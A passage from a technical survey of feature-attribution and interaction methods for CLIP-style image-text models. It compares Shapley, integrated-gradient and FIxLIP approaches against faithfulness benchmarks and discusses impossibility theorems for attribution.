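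The Metagame keeps the feature under study fixed. To analyse the attribution φᵢ of feature i, it treats all other features as players. The value of a set S of players is the attribution that i receives when only i and S are visible. The influence of j on i is the Shapley value of j in this game, and the individual effect of i is its attribution when everything else is hidden. By the completeness of the Shapley value,

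$$\phi_i=\varphi_{i\to i}+\sum_{j\ne i}\varphi_{j\to i}$$

Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli call this *hierarchical efficiency* and prove that several older indices have it. For example, a feature's Shapley value equals its own Shapley–Taylor number plus half the sum of its interactions. FIxLIP's conversion theorem has the same form, with p in place of one half. They also prove that when φᵢ is the Shapley value, the influences in the two directions sum to the Shapley–Taylor index. This result derives the index without the disputed axiom of interaction distribution, but it assumes the Metagame's construction.

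Hierarchical efficiency only preserves what the first-order method produces. In the last row of the table, gradient times input gives attributions that sum to 28 for an output of 10, and the Metagame divides all 28. When applied to Grad-ECLIP, it also divides attributions that violate completeness and the dummy axiom.

With Shapley values, two features always have equal influence on each other. With integrated gradients, x₁ has twice as much influence on x₂ as x₂ has on x₁, because x₂ is squared and so gets twice as much credit for their joint effect. Removing either feature destroys that effect completely, so the asymmetry comes only from how integrated gradients split credit.

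For CLIP, only the words are players, and the game is the Grad-ECLIP value of one patch as words are removed from the caption. By completeness, the words' influences on a patch sum to its value with the full caption minus its value with an empty one. The result is therefore a contrast with the empty caption, much like the heatmaps from integrated Jacobians. The method can distinguish objects that a single heatmap merges, and it improved every heatmap method tested with CLIP on a benchmark of this ability.

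### What interactions cost

All these indices average over exponentially many masks, so they can be computed exactly only for small games. The Metagame is exact for captions because they are short, and ten words have only 1,024 subsets. Longer inputs require sampling. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off between estimators. Those that use every sampled score for every interaction are fast but noisy. Regression is accurate but needs many samples, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features.

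ProxySHAP trains a proxy model that takes little compute, usually an ensemble of decision trees, to predict the scores of masked inputs. Each leaf of a tree corresponds to a simple condition on which features are visible and which are hidden, so its interactions have a closed form. The ensemble's interactions are the sum over all leaves. The time per interaction grows with the number of nodes, whereas the time for an earlier method, ProxySPEX, can grow exponentially with the depth of the trees.

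The proxy isn't the model, but linearity makes it possible to correct the difference. The interactions of the masking game v are those of the proxy plus those of the error:

$$\phi(v)=\phi(\hat v)+\phi(v-\hat v)$$

ProxySHAP can compute the first term exactly and estimate the second from the same sampled scores. With this correction, the result is exact once every mask has been sampled. But the correction is noisy. Thies and colleagues prove that for Shapley interactions of k ≥ 2 features, the variance is at most of order nᵏ⁻¹ divided by the number of samples, for a game of fixed size. For single features, it grows only with the logarithm of n. They recommend the correction for games with fewer than 30 features, or when the number of samples is much larger than nᵏ⁻¹.

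ProxySHAP was also tested on FIxLIP's game for two CLIP models, with 200 image-caption pairs, 60 to 72 features and between 1,000 and 100,000 model calls. Without the correction, it identified the most and least important features better than FIxLIP's own regression did. The correction made the computation about ten times slower and did not improve the result.

The best estimates for CLIP in this test are therefore the exact interactions of a set of decision trees. The axioms hold for the trees, but for CLIP only to the extent that the trees reproduce its scores. Two features that never appear on the same path through any tree get an interaction of zero, even if CLIP combines them.

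## Faithfulness: definitions, measurements and disagreements

An explanation is faithful if it predicts what the model does when its input changes. Researchers test different kinds of change, and a method that scores best on one measure can do badly on another. Some popular measures compare the explanation with what a person would point to, which doesn't test faithfulness.

### Predicting the scores of random masks

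The most direct test hides random patches and words and compares the model's scores with those that the explanation predicts. FIxLIP fits its numbers to minimise the squared error in this test. Most other heatmaps are not in units of the score, so Baniecki and colleagues compare rankings instead. They draw masks in which each feature is visible with probability p, add up the explanation's numbers for the visible features and pairs, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the model's scores. A correlation of 1 means that the sums rank the masks in the same order as the model's scores.

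The test used 1,000 image-caption pairs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and a CLIP model that splits each image into 49 patches. The methods from outside game theory reached correlations of only about 0.5. FIxLIP reached higher correlations, particularly when its p matched the test's, which is unsurprising because it is then fitted to masks from the same distribution.

The test also disadvantages methods that produce separate heatmaps for the image and caption. Doubling every number in the caption's heatmap changes the sums and can reorder the masks, even though a user would notice no difference. Grad-ECLIP's derivation doesn't determine the right ratio between its two heatmaps, since it uses one layer for images and adds up eight for captions.

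### Insertion and deletion

An insertion test starts from the baseline and reveals features from highest to lowest attribution. A deletion test starts from the full input and removes features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the score rises early during insertion and falls early during deletion. Researchers usually report the area under each curve, which should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

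An explanation that includes pairs of features doesn't give a single ranking of features. Baniecki and colleagues therefore use the explanation to find, for each size k, the set of k features with the highest predicted score and the set with the lowest. They subtract the actual score of the second set from that of the first, then add up these differences over all sizes. A random explanation gets 0 on average.

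For ordinary heatmaps, these tests depend only on the ranking. Doubling all Shapley values violates completeness but leaves both curves unchanged, so the tests can miss violations of that axiom. They can also conflict with symmetry. Suppose a photograph shows two identical dogs and a ball. The score gains 6 if at least one dog is visible and 2 if the ball is visible. The Shapley values are 3 for each dog and 2 for the ball.

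| Order | Scores during insertion | Scores during deletion |
|---|---|---|
| dog, other dog, ball (Shapley) | 6, 6, 8 | 8, 2, 0 |
| dog, ball, other dog | 6, 8, 8 | 8, 6, 0 |

The second order is the best possible for insertion, which rewards finding a small set of features that is enough for a high score. No attribution that satisfies symmetry can produce this order, because it ranks the ball between two interchangeable dogs. The Shapley order is the best possible for deletion, which rewards finding every copy of the evidence.

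Moeller and colleagues change one input at a time and leave the other intact. The table gives the areas under the curves for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO.

| Method | Image deletion (lower is better) | Image insertion (higher is better) | Text deletion (lower is better) | Text insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
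| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
| Random order | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

Integrated Jacobians did best in all four columns, but only barely beat InteractionLIME on text. On a second model, which Moeller and colleagues had fine-tuned on COCO, InteractionLIME did best on both text tests. The image results are less impressive than they look because the rival methods did about as well as a random order. The comparison included only pairwise methods, so it doesn't show whether integrated Jacobians rank patches better than an ordinary heatmap for the same caption.

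Baniecki and colleagues came to a different conclusion using 1,000 COCO pairs. Their test ranks patches and words together, and both integrated Jacobians and Grad-ECLIP failed to recover the right order. FIxLIP performed much better and found features whose removal raised the score. Fitting it with p = 0.7 gave better results while less than half the input was missing, and p = 0.3 did once half or more was missing.

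### Confidence drop, and an ablation that points the wrong way

Zhu and colleagues use two simpler measures. They remove the features with low attributions and record the *confidence drop* (how much the score falls) and the *confidence increase* (the percentage of cases where it rises). A low drop is good. Unlike an insertion curve, this test uses only one mask per input. If the attribution method also affects how much of the input remains, a broad heatmap has an advantage, because keeping everything would give a drop of zero.

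Narrowing Information Bottleneck had the best scores in most comparisons, which used a 49-patch CLIP model and three datasets. On Conceptual Captions, a set of captioned images from the web, its image drop was 0.94, against 1.12 for M2IB (lower is better). Its text drop was 0.27, against 0.80 for the runner-up, RISE, which averages random masks weighted by their scores. These numbers are not on the cosine scale, since a cosine can't fall by more than 2 and some methods had drops above 10. RISE had a slightly better image increase on ImageNet, and the attention rule of Chefer and colleagues had a slightly better text increase on Conceptual Captions, which contradicts the claim that Narrowing Information Bottleneck "consistently outperforms" its rivals.

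The method's guarantee applies to an integral, which the code approximates with ten steps. More steps should in principle bring the attributions closer to the complete ones, so if completeness helped on this benchmark, the text drop should shrink as the number of steps grows. The table gives the text drop for each number of steps.

| Steps | Conceptual Captions | ImageNet | Flickr8k |
|---|---|---|---|
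| 5 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| 15 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The text drop, where lower is better, grew with each increase in the number of steps on all three datasets, while the image drop barely changed. Zhu and colleagues describe the change on Conceptual Captions as a slight improvement, although the text drop there more than doubled. They also name ten steps as the best setting for both drops, but five steps gave the best text drop on every dataset.

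The best text results come from the setting that should match the theorem least closely. A rough sum may happen to rank words better than the exact integral does, or even twenty steps may be too few for the sum to converge. Reporting the gap between the attributions' sum and the required total would help to settle this.

The results also depend on the layer. Moving the bottleneck from layer 3 to layer 9 reduced the text drop on ImageNet from 2.37 to 0.42 but increased the image drop from 0.69 to 0.90. The image drop was also higher at layer 9 than at layer 3 on the other two datasets. Completeness holds for the exact integral at every layer, so it gives no basis for choosing one.

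### Agreement with people

Many benchmarks check whether a heatmap highlights the object that a word names. Moeller and colleagues select the caption's words for an object, such as "clock", and compare the heatmap for those words with a box that annotators drew around the object. *Pointing-game accuracy* is the percentage of cases in which the patch with the highest attribution lies inside the box. *Pointing-game energy* is the percentage of the positive attribution that lies inside it.

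Integrated Jacobians had an accuracy of 79.0% and a median energy of 72.3% on about 3,500 COCO pairs with OpenAI's CLIP. Interaction-CAM, the next best, had 54.6% and 38.6%. On 8,000 pairs from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs, integrated Jacobians had 72.1% and 64.4%.

These numbers don't measure faithfulness, because an object detector with no access to CLIP could score close to 100%. They also depend on the model. With the same explanation method, fine-tuning on COCO raised the median energy from 49.4% to 71.1% for a CLIP model trained on LAION, a public set of web images. For this reason, Moeller and colleagues also use the measure to study the models. They examined about 200 cases per model in which less than a fifth of the positive attribution fell inside the box. Roughly half were scenes whose objects usually appear together, such as bathrooms and baseball fields.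 CLIP may be using the bath to recognise the sink, in which case the low score reflects the model's behaviour.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing faithfulness without grey squares or missing words. They replaced one object in a caption with a plausible wrong one and checked whether this lowered the score and the attribution between the new word and the original object's box. In 100 hand-annotated COCO pairs, each fell about 95% of the time. In 500 automatically generated captions, the score fell in 89% of cases and the attribution in 74%. The study reports these percentages separately, so it isn't clear how often both fell for the same caption.

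*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (August 2026) compares attributions with human eye movements instead of boxes. It uses 18 pictures from a 1999 experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide. When people in that experiment heard "the boy will eat", they looked at the cake before anyone mentioned it, because it was the only edible object in the scene. After "the boy will move", they looked at several movable objects.

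The researchers computed integrated Jacobians for each full sentence and summed the columns for the words up to each point. They set negative values to zero and rescaled the rest to sum to 1. They measured how much more attribution the target object received than the average of the other objects. Before the noun, this preference was 0.27 higher with verbs like "eat" than with verbs like "move", on average over four CLIP models (p < 0.001). At the noun itself, the difference was close to zero, as in the human data. A baseline that used only the text encoder showed a weak, non-significant trend in the same direction.

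This is evidence that CLIP's attributions resemble a human gaze pattern, but it doesn't show that they are faithful to CLIP. The researchers did not hide the cake to see whether the score fell. They also excluded a fifth model because its attributions to the target were already negative at the verb. This was reasonable in a study of human gaze, but the negative values could be the correct explanation of that model. They kept the step that discards negative values partly because it worked best among the alternatives they tried.

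Reading the attributions as predictions made before the noun is also a problem, because the noun can influence the attribution to "eat" in the full sentence. CLIP's text encoder prevents later words from affecting the hidden state at "eat", but the attribution also depends on how the end marker uses that state, and the end marker can draw on the whole sentence, including "cake". Running the method on sentences that stop at the verb would avoid this problem.

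### A pointing game with four pictures

Baniecki and colleagues designed a pointing game for explanations that assign values to patch-word pairs. They combine four ImageNet pictures into a grid and use a caption that names between one and four of the objects. A value is correct if it is positive and the patch belongs to the picture that the word names, or if it is negative and the patch belongs to another picture. The *recognition score* is the sum of the magnitudes of the correct values divided by the sum of the magnitudes of all values.

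This again measures agreement with an assumed right answer, although a grid of random pictures gives the model less helpful context. The papers give 0.25 as the score of a random method, which is right if all the numbers are positive. But if the signs are random too, the expected score is 0.5, and a table with −1 in every cell scores 0.75.

Heatmaps with one number per patch can hardly do well here. Taken literally, the definition sets their pair numbers to zero, which makes the score 0/0, so a researcher must first turn the heatmap into a table. The simplest way is to use the same heatmap for every word. Let P be the heatmap's total, with no negative numbers, and let P_k be the part in the picture that word k names. With K words, the recognition score is

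$$\frac{\sum_k P_k}{K\,P}\le\frac1K$$

Even a perfect heatmap can therefore score at most 1/2 with two objects, 1/3 with three and 1/4 with four. The table compares this limit with results that Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli report for a CLIP model with 196 patches. "Lifted" means that the Metagame turned the heatmap into numbers for pairs of patches and words by removing words from the caption.

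| Method | 1 object | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for one shared heatmap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Attention relevance | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Attention relevance, lifted | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Grad-ECLIP, lifted | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| FIxLIP | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

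With two or more objects, the ordinary heatmaps score at or just below the limit. Their low scores come almost entirely from the format of the explanation, so they are weak evidence of whether the heatmaps highlight the right pictures. In the earlier FIxLIP experiment, which used 500 inputs and a 49-patch model, both methods scored 0.28 with four objects, so its conversion must have differed slightly. Shapley values reached 0.37 there. Negative numbers can raise a shared heatmap above the limit, because a negative patch counts as correct for every word except its own.

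A fair test of an ordinary heatmap would compute a new one for each word. The Metagame does a more elaborate version of this, called lifting. Lifting raised the score of MaskCLIP, a map based on similarities between patch features and the caption, from between 0.25 and 0.30 to between 0.86 and 0.89. Attention relevance violates completeness, the dummy axiom, linearity and implementation invariance, but once lifted it beat both FIxLIP and integrated Jacobians.

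The advantage over those two is not consistent. Lifted Grad-ECLIP scored slightly below integrated Jacobians with two, three and four objects. On MetaCLIP-2, a larger and newer model, the gap with two objects was 0.76 versus 0.81, and lifted attention relevance only tied with integrated Jacobians at four objects. FIxLIP scored lowest of these pairwise methods on that model, between 0.66 and 0.75.

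Recognition scores also depend on the encoder. With 32-pixel patches, FIxLIP scored about 0.90 on SigLIP 2 and between 0.81 and 0.85 on CLIP. Baniecki and colleagues conclude that cross-modal interactions explain SigLIP 2 more faithfully than CLIP. But SigLIP 2 might instead be better at matching words to pictures, and the measure can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why the rankings reverse

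In the 500-input experiment, integrated Jacobians had the highest recognition scores with two or more objects, reaching 0.92 with four, compared with 0.86 for the best version of FIxLIP. With the same model, integrated Jacobians did badly on insertion and deletion. The toy model reproduces this reversal. The table uses the plain dot product and weights all sixteen masks equally. The middle column shows Baniecki and colleagues' combined measure of insertion and deletion, with ties broken at random.

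| Explanation | Rank correlation | Insertion minus deletion | Recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.94 | 7 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.87 | 2 | 1.00 |
| FIxLIP | 1.00 | 8 | 1.00 |

Integrated Jacobians give 2 to each matching pair and nothing to any single feature. The recognition score ignores single features, so this omission doesn't affect it. The other two tests include masks such as the ball patch with the word "dog". The matrix predicts 0 for this mask and 2 for the dog patch with "dog", but the model gives both a score of 3. For masks with one visible feature, the matrix always predicts 0, so it can't rank them.

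Shapley values include each feature's own effect, which is enough to rank most masks correctly, but they don't show which word a patch interacts with. FIxLIP includes both individual effects and interactions, and it fits this simple game exactly. Integrated Jacobians would give the same results if we added the single-feature terms from the exact sum, which are 2 for the ball patch and 1 for the word "dog". Baniecki and colleagues tested integrated Jacobians without these terms, and they also attribute the method's poor ranking to the missing terms.

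The omission matters less in Moeller and colleagues' own deletion tests. When the caption stays fixed, a patch's total leaves out only the effect the patch would still have if padding replaced the caption. The test doesn't involve the single effects of words or compare patches with words. The two papers therefore don't contradict each other, even though one reports the best deletion results and the other reports a failure.

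### Searching for a high insertion score

If the goal is to score well on insertion, one can skip attribution and search directly for the regions that produce the highest score. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) does this with CLIP as an ImageNet classifier, using the probability of a class as the target.

TRACE divides each image into 64 regions and searches for the best set of a fixed size, usually eight regions. In each of five rounds, it draws 32 random sets, shows the model only the regions in each set, and keeps the best seven sets. It then makes the regions in those seven sets more likely to be drawn in the next round. If the user needs a full ranking, the method orders the regions it found, and a greedy search adds the rest one at a time, each time choosing the region that raises the probability most.

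The table gives the areas for a CLIP model with a convolutional image encoder, on images from Gu and colleagues' "Correct" split.

| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradients | 0.339 | 0.210 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.343 | 0.219 |
| RISE | 0.450 | 0.111 |
| Greedy search | 0.668 | 0.046 |
| TRACE, then greedy search | 0.685 | 0.072 |

Searching beats every attribution method in the comparison by a wide margin on both measures. But improving insertion further made deletion worse. The same happened with a large Vision Transformer version of CLIP on 100 images, where TRACE raised the insertion area from 0.839 to 0.872 and the deletion area from 0.108 to 0.120. We would expect this from the example with two dogs, because TRACE searches for a sufficient set, which need not include a second copy of the same evidence.

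Gu and colleagues give a similar explanation of why Shapley values are not designed for this test. A region can contribute a lot on average but add nothing once a similar region is visible. Another may matter only in combination with other regions. They also found that the best sets are not nested. The top four regions from a search for six overlapped by only 43% on average with the regions from a search for four. Random sampling may explain part of this difference, but a single ranking can't represent it.

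An ordering of regions with a high insertion score is also a questionable explanation of the model's output for the original photograph. For the Repair split, Gu and colleagues report the highest probability reached during insertion. Every sequence ends with the whole photograph, so the average probability for whole photographs can't exceed the lowest result in their table, which is 0.187 for the convolutional model. TRACE with greedy search found subsets that averaged 0.556, about three times as much. Such a subset may be useful for correcting the model's answer, but it doesn't explain why the model gave the whole photograph a low probability, since that also depends on the regions the search left out.

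### What satisfying an axiom has predicted

The best evidence for the axioms comes from image-to-image search, where Hamilton and colleagues measured both faithfulness and violations of completeness on the same networks. They used pairs of images with shared objects from PASCAL VOC, a standard set of photographs with outlined objects. To measure faithfulness, they blurred the 30% of pixels with the highest attributions and recorded how much the similarity changed. The table compares Grad-CAM with its integrated version at the same layer, where "Gap" is the average violation of completeness.

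| Network | Grad-CAM: gap | Grad-CAM: faithfulness | Integrated: gap | Integrated: faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 12.8 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| MoCo v2 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.9 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| VGG-11 | 4.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Faithfulness improved on all four networks when completeness was restored, but the size of the completeness gap didn't predict the size of the improvement. Grad-CAM's gap was over 30 times larger on ResNet-50 than on MoCo v2, yet faithfulness rose by roughly a third on both. The integrated version also removes the gradient averaging across locations that makes Grad-CAM violate the dummy axiom. That averaging can change which locations rank highest, whereas a completeness gap can come from scale alone. Removing it may therefore well account for the improvement, but the experiment can't separate the effects of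 the two changes.

Other comparisons in the same study suggest that completeness alone adds little. Two Shapley-based methods, one for image regions and one for locations in the network's grid, both had gaps of 0.00. Their faithfulness still differed, for example 0.30 and 0.25 on MoCo v2, so the choice of features mattered.

To measure the faithfulness of pairwise explanations, Hamilton and colleagues selected an object in one image, used the explanation to find its counterpart in the other, hid everything else, and measured the similarity of what remained. A second-order version of LIME, which fits a formula to random masks without enforcing completeness, had completeness gaps between 0.06 and 0.14, while the Shapley–Taylor estimate had gaps of 0.01. Despite this difference, both methods had faithfulness scores of 0.54, 0.74, 0.77 and 0.71 on the four networks, to two decimals.

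With CLIP, some axiomatic methods performed only about as well as raw gradients. Zhu and colleagues tested MFABA, which they describe as satisfying sensitivity and implementation invariance. Its image confidence drop on Flickr8k was 12.07, against 12.15 for raw gradients and 2.62 for attention relevance, which violates implementation invariance. Gu and colleagues found integrated gradients only 0.004 ahead of raw gradients on insertion and slightly behind on deletion. A plausible reason, offered by Hamilton and colleagues, is that trained networks ignore small changes to single pixels, so pixel gradients carry little information. Integrating these gradients gives attributions that sum to the right total, but it doesn't guarantee that their ranking will hold when whole regions are removed.

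So far, completeness has predicted measured performance poorly, and the case for the dummy axiom rests mainly on one comparison that also changed something else. The form of the explanation has been a better predictor. Methods that score pairs pass tests about pairs, and methods that include single-feature effects do better when the test hides patches and words together. A sharper experiment would take a single method and fix its axiom violations one at a time, keeping the features, baseline and test masks the same.

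## What the axioms do not guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that integrated gradients, the Shapley value and similar methods can't guarantee that a patch's attribution predicts how the score will respond when the patch changes, although people often read attributions this way. The score may not rise when a patch with a large positive attribution becomes brighter or clearer, and changing a patch with zero attribution may still affect it.

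### The impossibility theorem

The theorem is about a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value. The user must choose between two answers, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls", using only the attributions.

The attribution method must be complete and linear. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. By completeness, that attribution equals the function's value at the input minus its value at the baseline, or minus its average over several baselines.

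The model class must be rich enough to include models that behave in either of the two ways within the range and continue piecewise linearly outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this. The baseline must also lie at least partly outside the range.

Now take any rule that turns attributions into a choice, with or without some randomness. Its specificity is its lowest probability of choosing correctly over all models for which the first answer is true. Its sensitivity is the same quantity for the second answer. Under the premises above, every rule satisfies

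$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the model and picks the second answer with a fixed probability achieves equality, so no rule based on the attributions can guarantee more than random guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Let b be the brightness of a patch, with 0 for the grey baseline and 1 for the photograph, and suppose the user asks about brightness between 0.5 and 1.5. Each model's score is linear between consecutive values in the table.

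| Model | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 1.5 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

Every complete method gives A, B and C the same attribution, 4, although around the photograph A's score rises, B's falls and C's stays flat. If a rule outputs "rises" with probability q when the attribution is 4, it is right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, so its two worst-case rates can't sum to more than 1. Model D behaves exactly like A within the range but gets an attribution of zero. The general proof works the same way. However the model behaves near the input, one can choose the slope outside the range so that the score at the baseline produces any desired attribution.

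Averaging over many baselines doesn't guarantee that a feature's Shapley value has the same sign as the function's slope in that feature. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives the example x₁ − x₂² at the point (16, 4), where the slope in x₂ is −8. The Shapley value of x₂ is −3 if x₂ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the background data, but +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8.

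### How often the failure occurs

The theorem is about the worst case in a class of models, so it doesn't imply that attributions mislead half the time in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how often attributions fail on average for models of the form axⁿ − x with a random a. They find that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign for the slope at least a quarter of the time. The calculation needs a baseline whose mean is zero, but the proposition omits this condition. With n = 2 and a single baseline at 0.8, which the stated conditions allow, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time.

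Their experiments are better evidence. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of small images, and varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Raw gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The image features were single pixels, so the result might differ for patches.

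Raw gradients violate completeness, but they can be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. How small the changes must be depends on the model. The relevant proposition claims that a single range works for a whole class of differentiable models, but its proof only establishes a range for each model separately. For any fixed range, a rich class contains models whose slope changes within it, and the gradient fails on those as well.

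### What the theorem is not

Completeness and linearity are compatible, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove in an appendix that SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both. Their theorem shows that satisfying both is not enough to answer a certain question. It does not predict that methods will disagree, since all complete methods agree on the four models above. Sarpong and Commey are therefore wrong to summarise the result as showing that no method can satisfy "a small set of reasonable desiderata", so that methods are bound to disagree.

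Some desiderata do conflict. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The conflict arises because retraining the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed can change which feature ranks first.

### Does it reach image-text models?

With the caption fixed, the score is an ordinary function of the image, and having two encoders does not exempt it from the theorem. Any function s of the image with values between −1 and 1 is the cosine between the caption vector (1, 0) and the image vector (s, √(1 − s²)). If the score is a dot product and the image encoder is a large enough ReLU network, the theorem applies without modification.

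The extension of the proof to CLIP's own architecture is a plausible conjecture. Networks with attention, normalisation and a cosine can probably approximate the required functions, but the proof needs two models with exactly equal attributions, which approximation does not guarantee. How badly attributions mislead on a particular trained CLIP is an empirical question, and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments used no image-text models.

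The theorem also leaves out what people most often ask about CLIP: what happens when a patch disappears? A hidden patch takes its baseline value, whereas the theorem requires a baseline outside the range of changes. A patch that is either visible or hidden also has only two values, too few for the proof. But a short argument, original here, leads to a similar conclusion for the Shapley value. In the game

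$$v=a\,x_1+c\,x_2+b\,x_1x_2$$

the first patch has the Shapley value a + b/2, while hiding it lowers the full score by a + b. One can choose a, b and c to produce any Shapley values together with any effect of hiding. With a = c = 1 and b = −2, both patches have the value zero, yet hiding either one raises the score by 1.

*Pairwise attributions* fall outside the theorem, which is about one number per feature, but the same construction shows they have the same limitation. Let the image embedding be a single number, the score of model A, B or C at brightness b, and let the text embedding be 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. Integrated Jacobians give the patch and the word a joint attribution of 4 in all three models, so we can't tell from the attribution matrix whether a brighter patch would increase the similarity.

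FIxLIP's *Banzhaf interactions* are not complete, so a premise of the theorem fails and nothing follows from it. A direct argument (again original) gets to much the same place. Take any masking game and add the term

$$t\,(x_1-p)(x_2-p)(y_1-p)$$

The term t(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p)(y₁ − p) averages to zero over each of its three features, so adding it doesn't change FIxLIP's best fit or any number in the explanation. But it changes the effect of hiding the first patch by t(1 − p)², which can be any amount. A dual encoder can compute the term in one coordinate by multiplying t(x₁ − p)(x₂ − p) on the image side by y₁ − p on the text side. It is not known in general whether trained CLIP models contain large terms of this kind. The error of the fit on a given image-text pair is a clue, because the fit can miss only joint effects of three or more features.

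### Ways round the theorem

Leave-one-out violates completeness, but it measures exactly how much hiding a patch changes the similarity. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this general approach of querying the model directly. If the output can't change faster than some known rate, a model that responds noticeably to a feature must do so over a range of values, and enough random trials will find it. For ten pixels, they estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect over 90% of the models whose output moves by more than 1% when the pixels change by 5%, with no false alarms. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features. For CLIP, testing one patch takes a single extra image encoding, but testing every combination of 49 patches would take 2⁴⁹ encodings.

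One could also restrict the class of models. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, so some restriction must work. Limiting how fast the output can change isn't enough, because the impossibility proof still holds. Requiring the dual-encoder form isn't enough either, as the examples above show. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per feature can't model even some very simple functions with only one group of correlated features. It also gives a positive result for attributions to groups of features.

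Bilodeau and colleagues mainly advise defining the task before choosing a method. Completeness matters for dividing a score, but not for predicting what happens when a patch is removed. The choice among interaction indices also depends on the task.

### Do the axioms single out one method?

Once someone has chosen the masking game, the Shapley value can be defended as the only fair way to divide a score, even if it fails to predict anything else. Without that choice, the defense doesn't work.

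Sundararajan and Najmi show how much depends on this step. Suppose almost all data points have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and consider a rare point where both are 5. The model computes y² and does not use x. If the game replaces hidden features with their average given the visible ones, x and y each get a Shapley value of 11.25. The original axioms still hold for the game, but the dummy axiom fails for the model because x gets credit without affecting the output.

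This version of the Shapley value also isn't linear in the sense that the impossibility theorem requires. For the model y² + x, the two terms account for 22.5 and 4 points on their own, yet each variable gets 13.25. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar impossibility result for this version but leave the proof to future work.

The even split across features occurs under every model when each feature value of an input appears nowhere else in the data, because knowing any one value then identifies the input. Image patches almost never recur exactly, so matching visible patches against training photographs would produce a uniform heatmap. Smoothing the match avoids this, but Sundararajan and Najmi found no clear way to decide how much to smooth.

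The original uniqueness claim for integrated gradients was false. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, relying on Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out that the theorem assumes that costs never fall as demand rises and that nobody's share can be negative, and neither condition holds for neural networks.

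A small example shows what goes wrong. Take x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), and let the path go once around the unit square before it finishes:

(0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1) → (0, 1) → (0, 0) → (1, 0) → (1, 1)

Adding up the changes along each leg gives x₁ an attribution of −1 and x₂ an attribution of 2. These sum to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But the function never decreases when either variable increases, so averaging over paths that only move forward could not produce a negative attribution.

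In the study, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn repair the claim with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature receive a negative attribution when the function never decreases between baseline and input. They also note that the flaw undermines Sundararajan and Najmi's claim that proportionality helps single out integrated gradients.

Lerma and Lucas noticed in 2021 that symmetry doesn't single out the straight line among individual paths either. If each feature moves at a pace that depends on its own start and end values, two features with the same start and end still move together, which is all symmetry requires. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* later proved a sound version of the uniqueness claim, in which only integrated gradients satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and an axiom called symmetric monotonicity.

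These path methods are all complete and linear, so the impossibility theorem applies to each. Agreeing on the best one would settle how to divide a score but wouldn't help a user predict the effect of a change.

### Testing whether a concept matters

Some researchers set division aside and guarantee something else, such as a limit on false alarms. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, test whether a concept like "stripes" matters to a prediction. Their classifier is CLIP or a similar model that compares a photograph with "A photo of a zebra" and other class names. The amount of a concept in a photograph is the similarity between the image embedding and the concept's text embedding. For each concept, they test one of three claims that it does not matter:

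- Across all images, the prediction is statistically independent of the concept.
- The prediction is independent of the concept once the amounts of all other listed concepts are known.
- For one image, fixing the concept at its observed amount, in addition to some other concepts, doesn't change the distribution of predictions.

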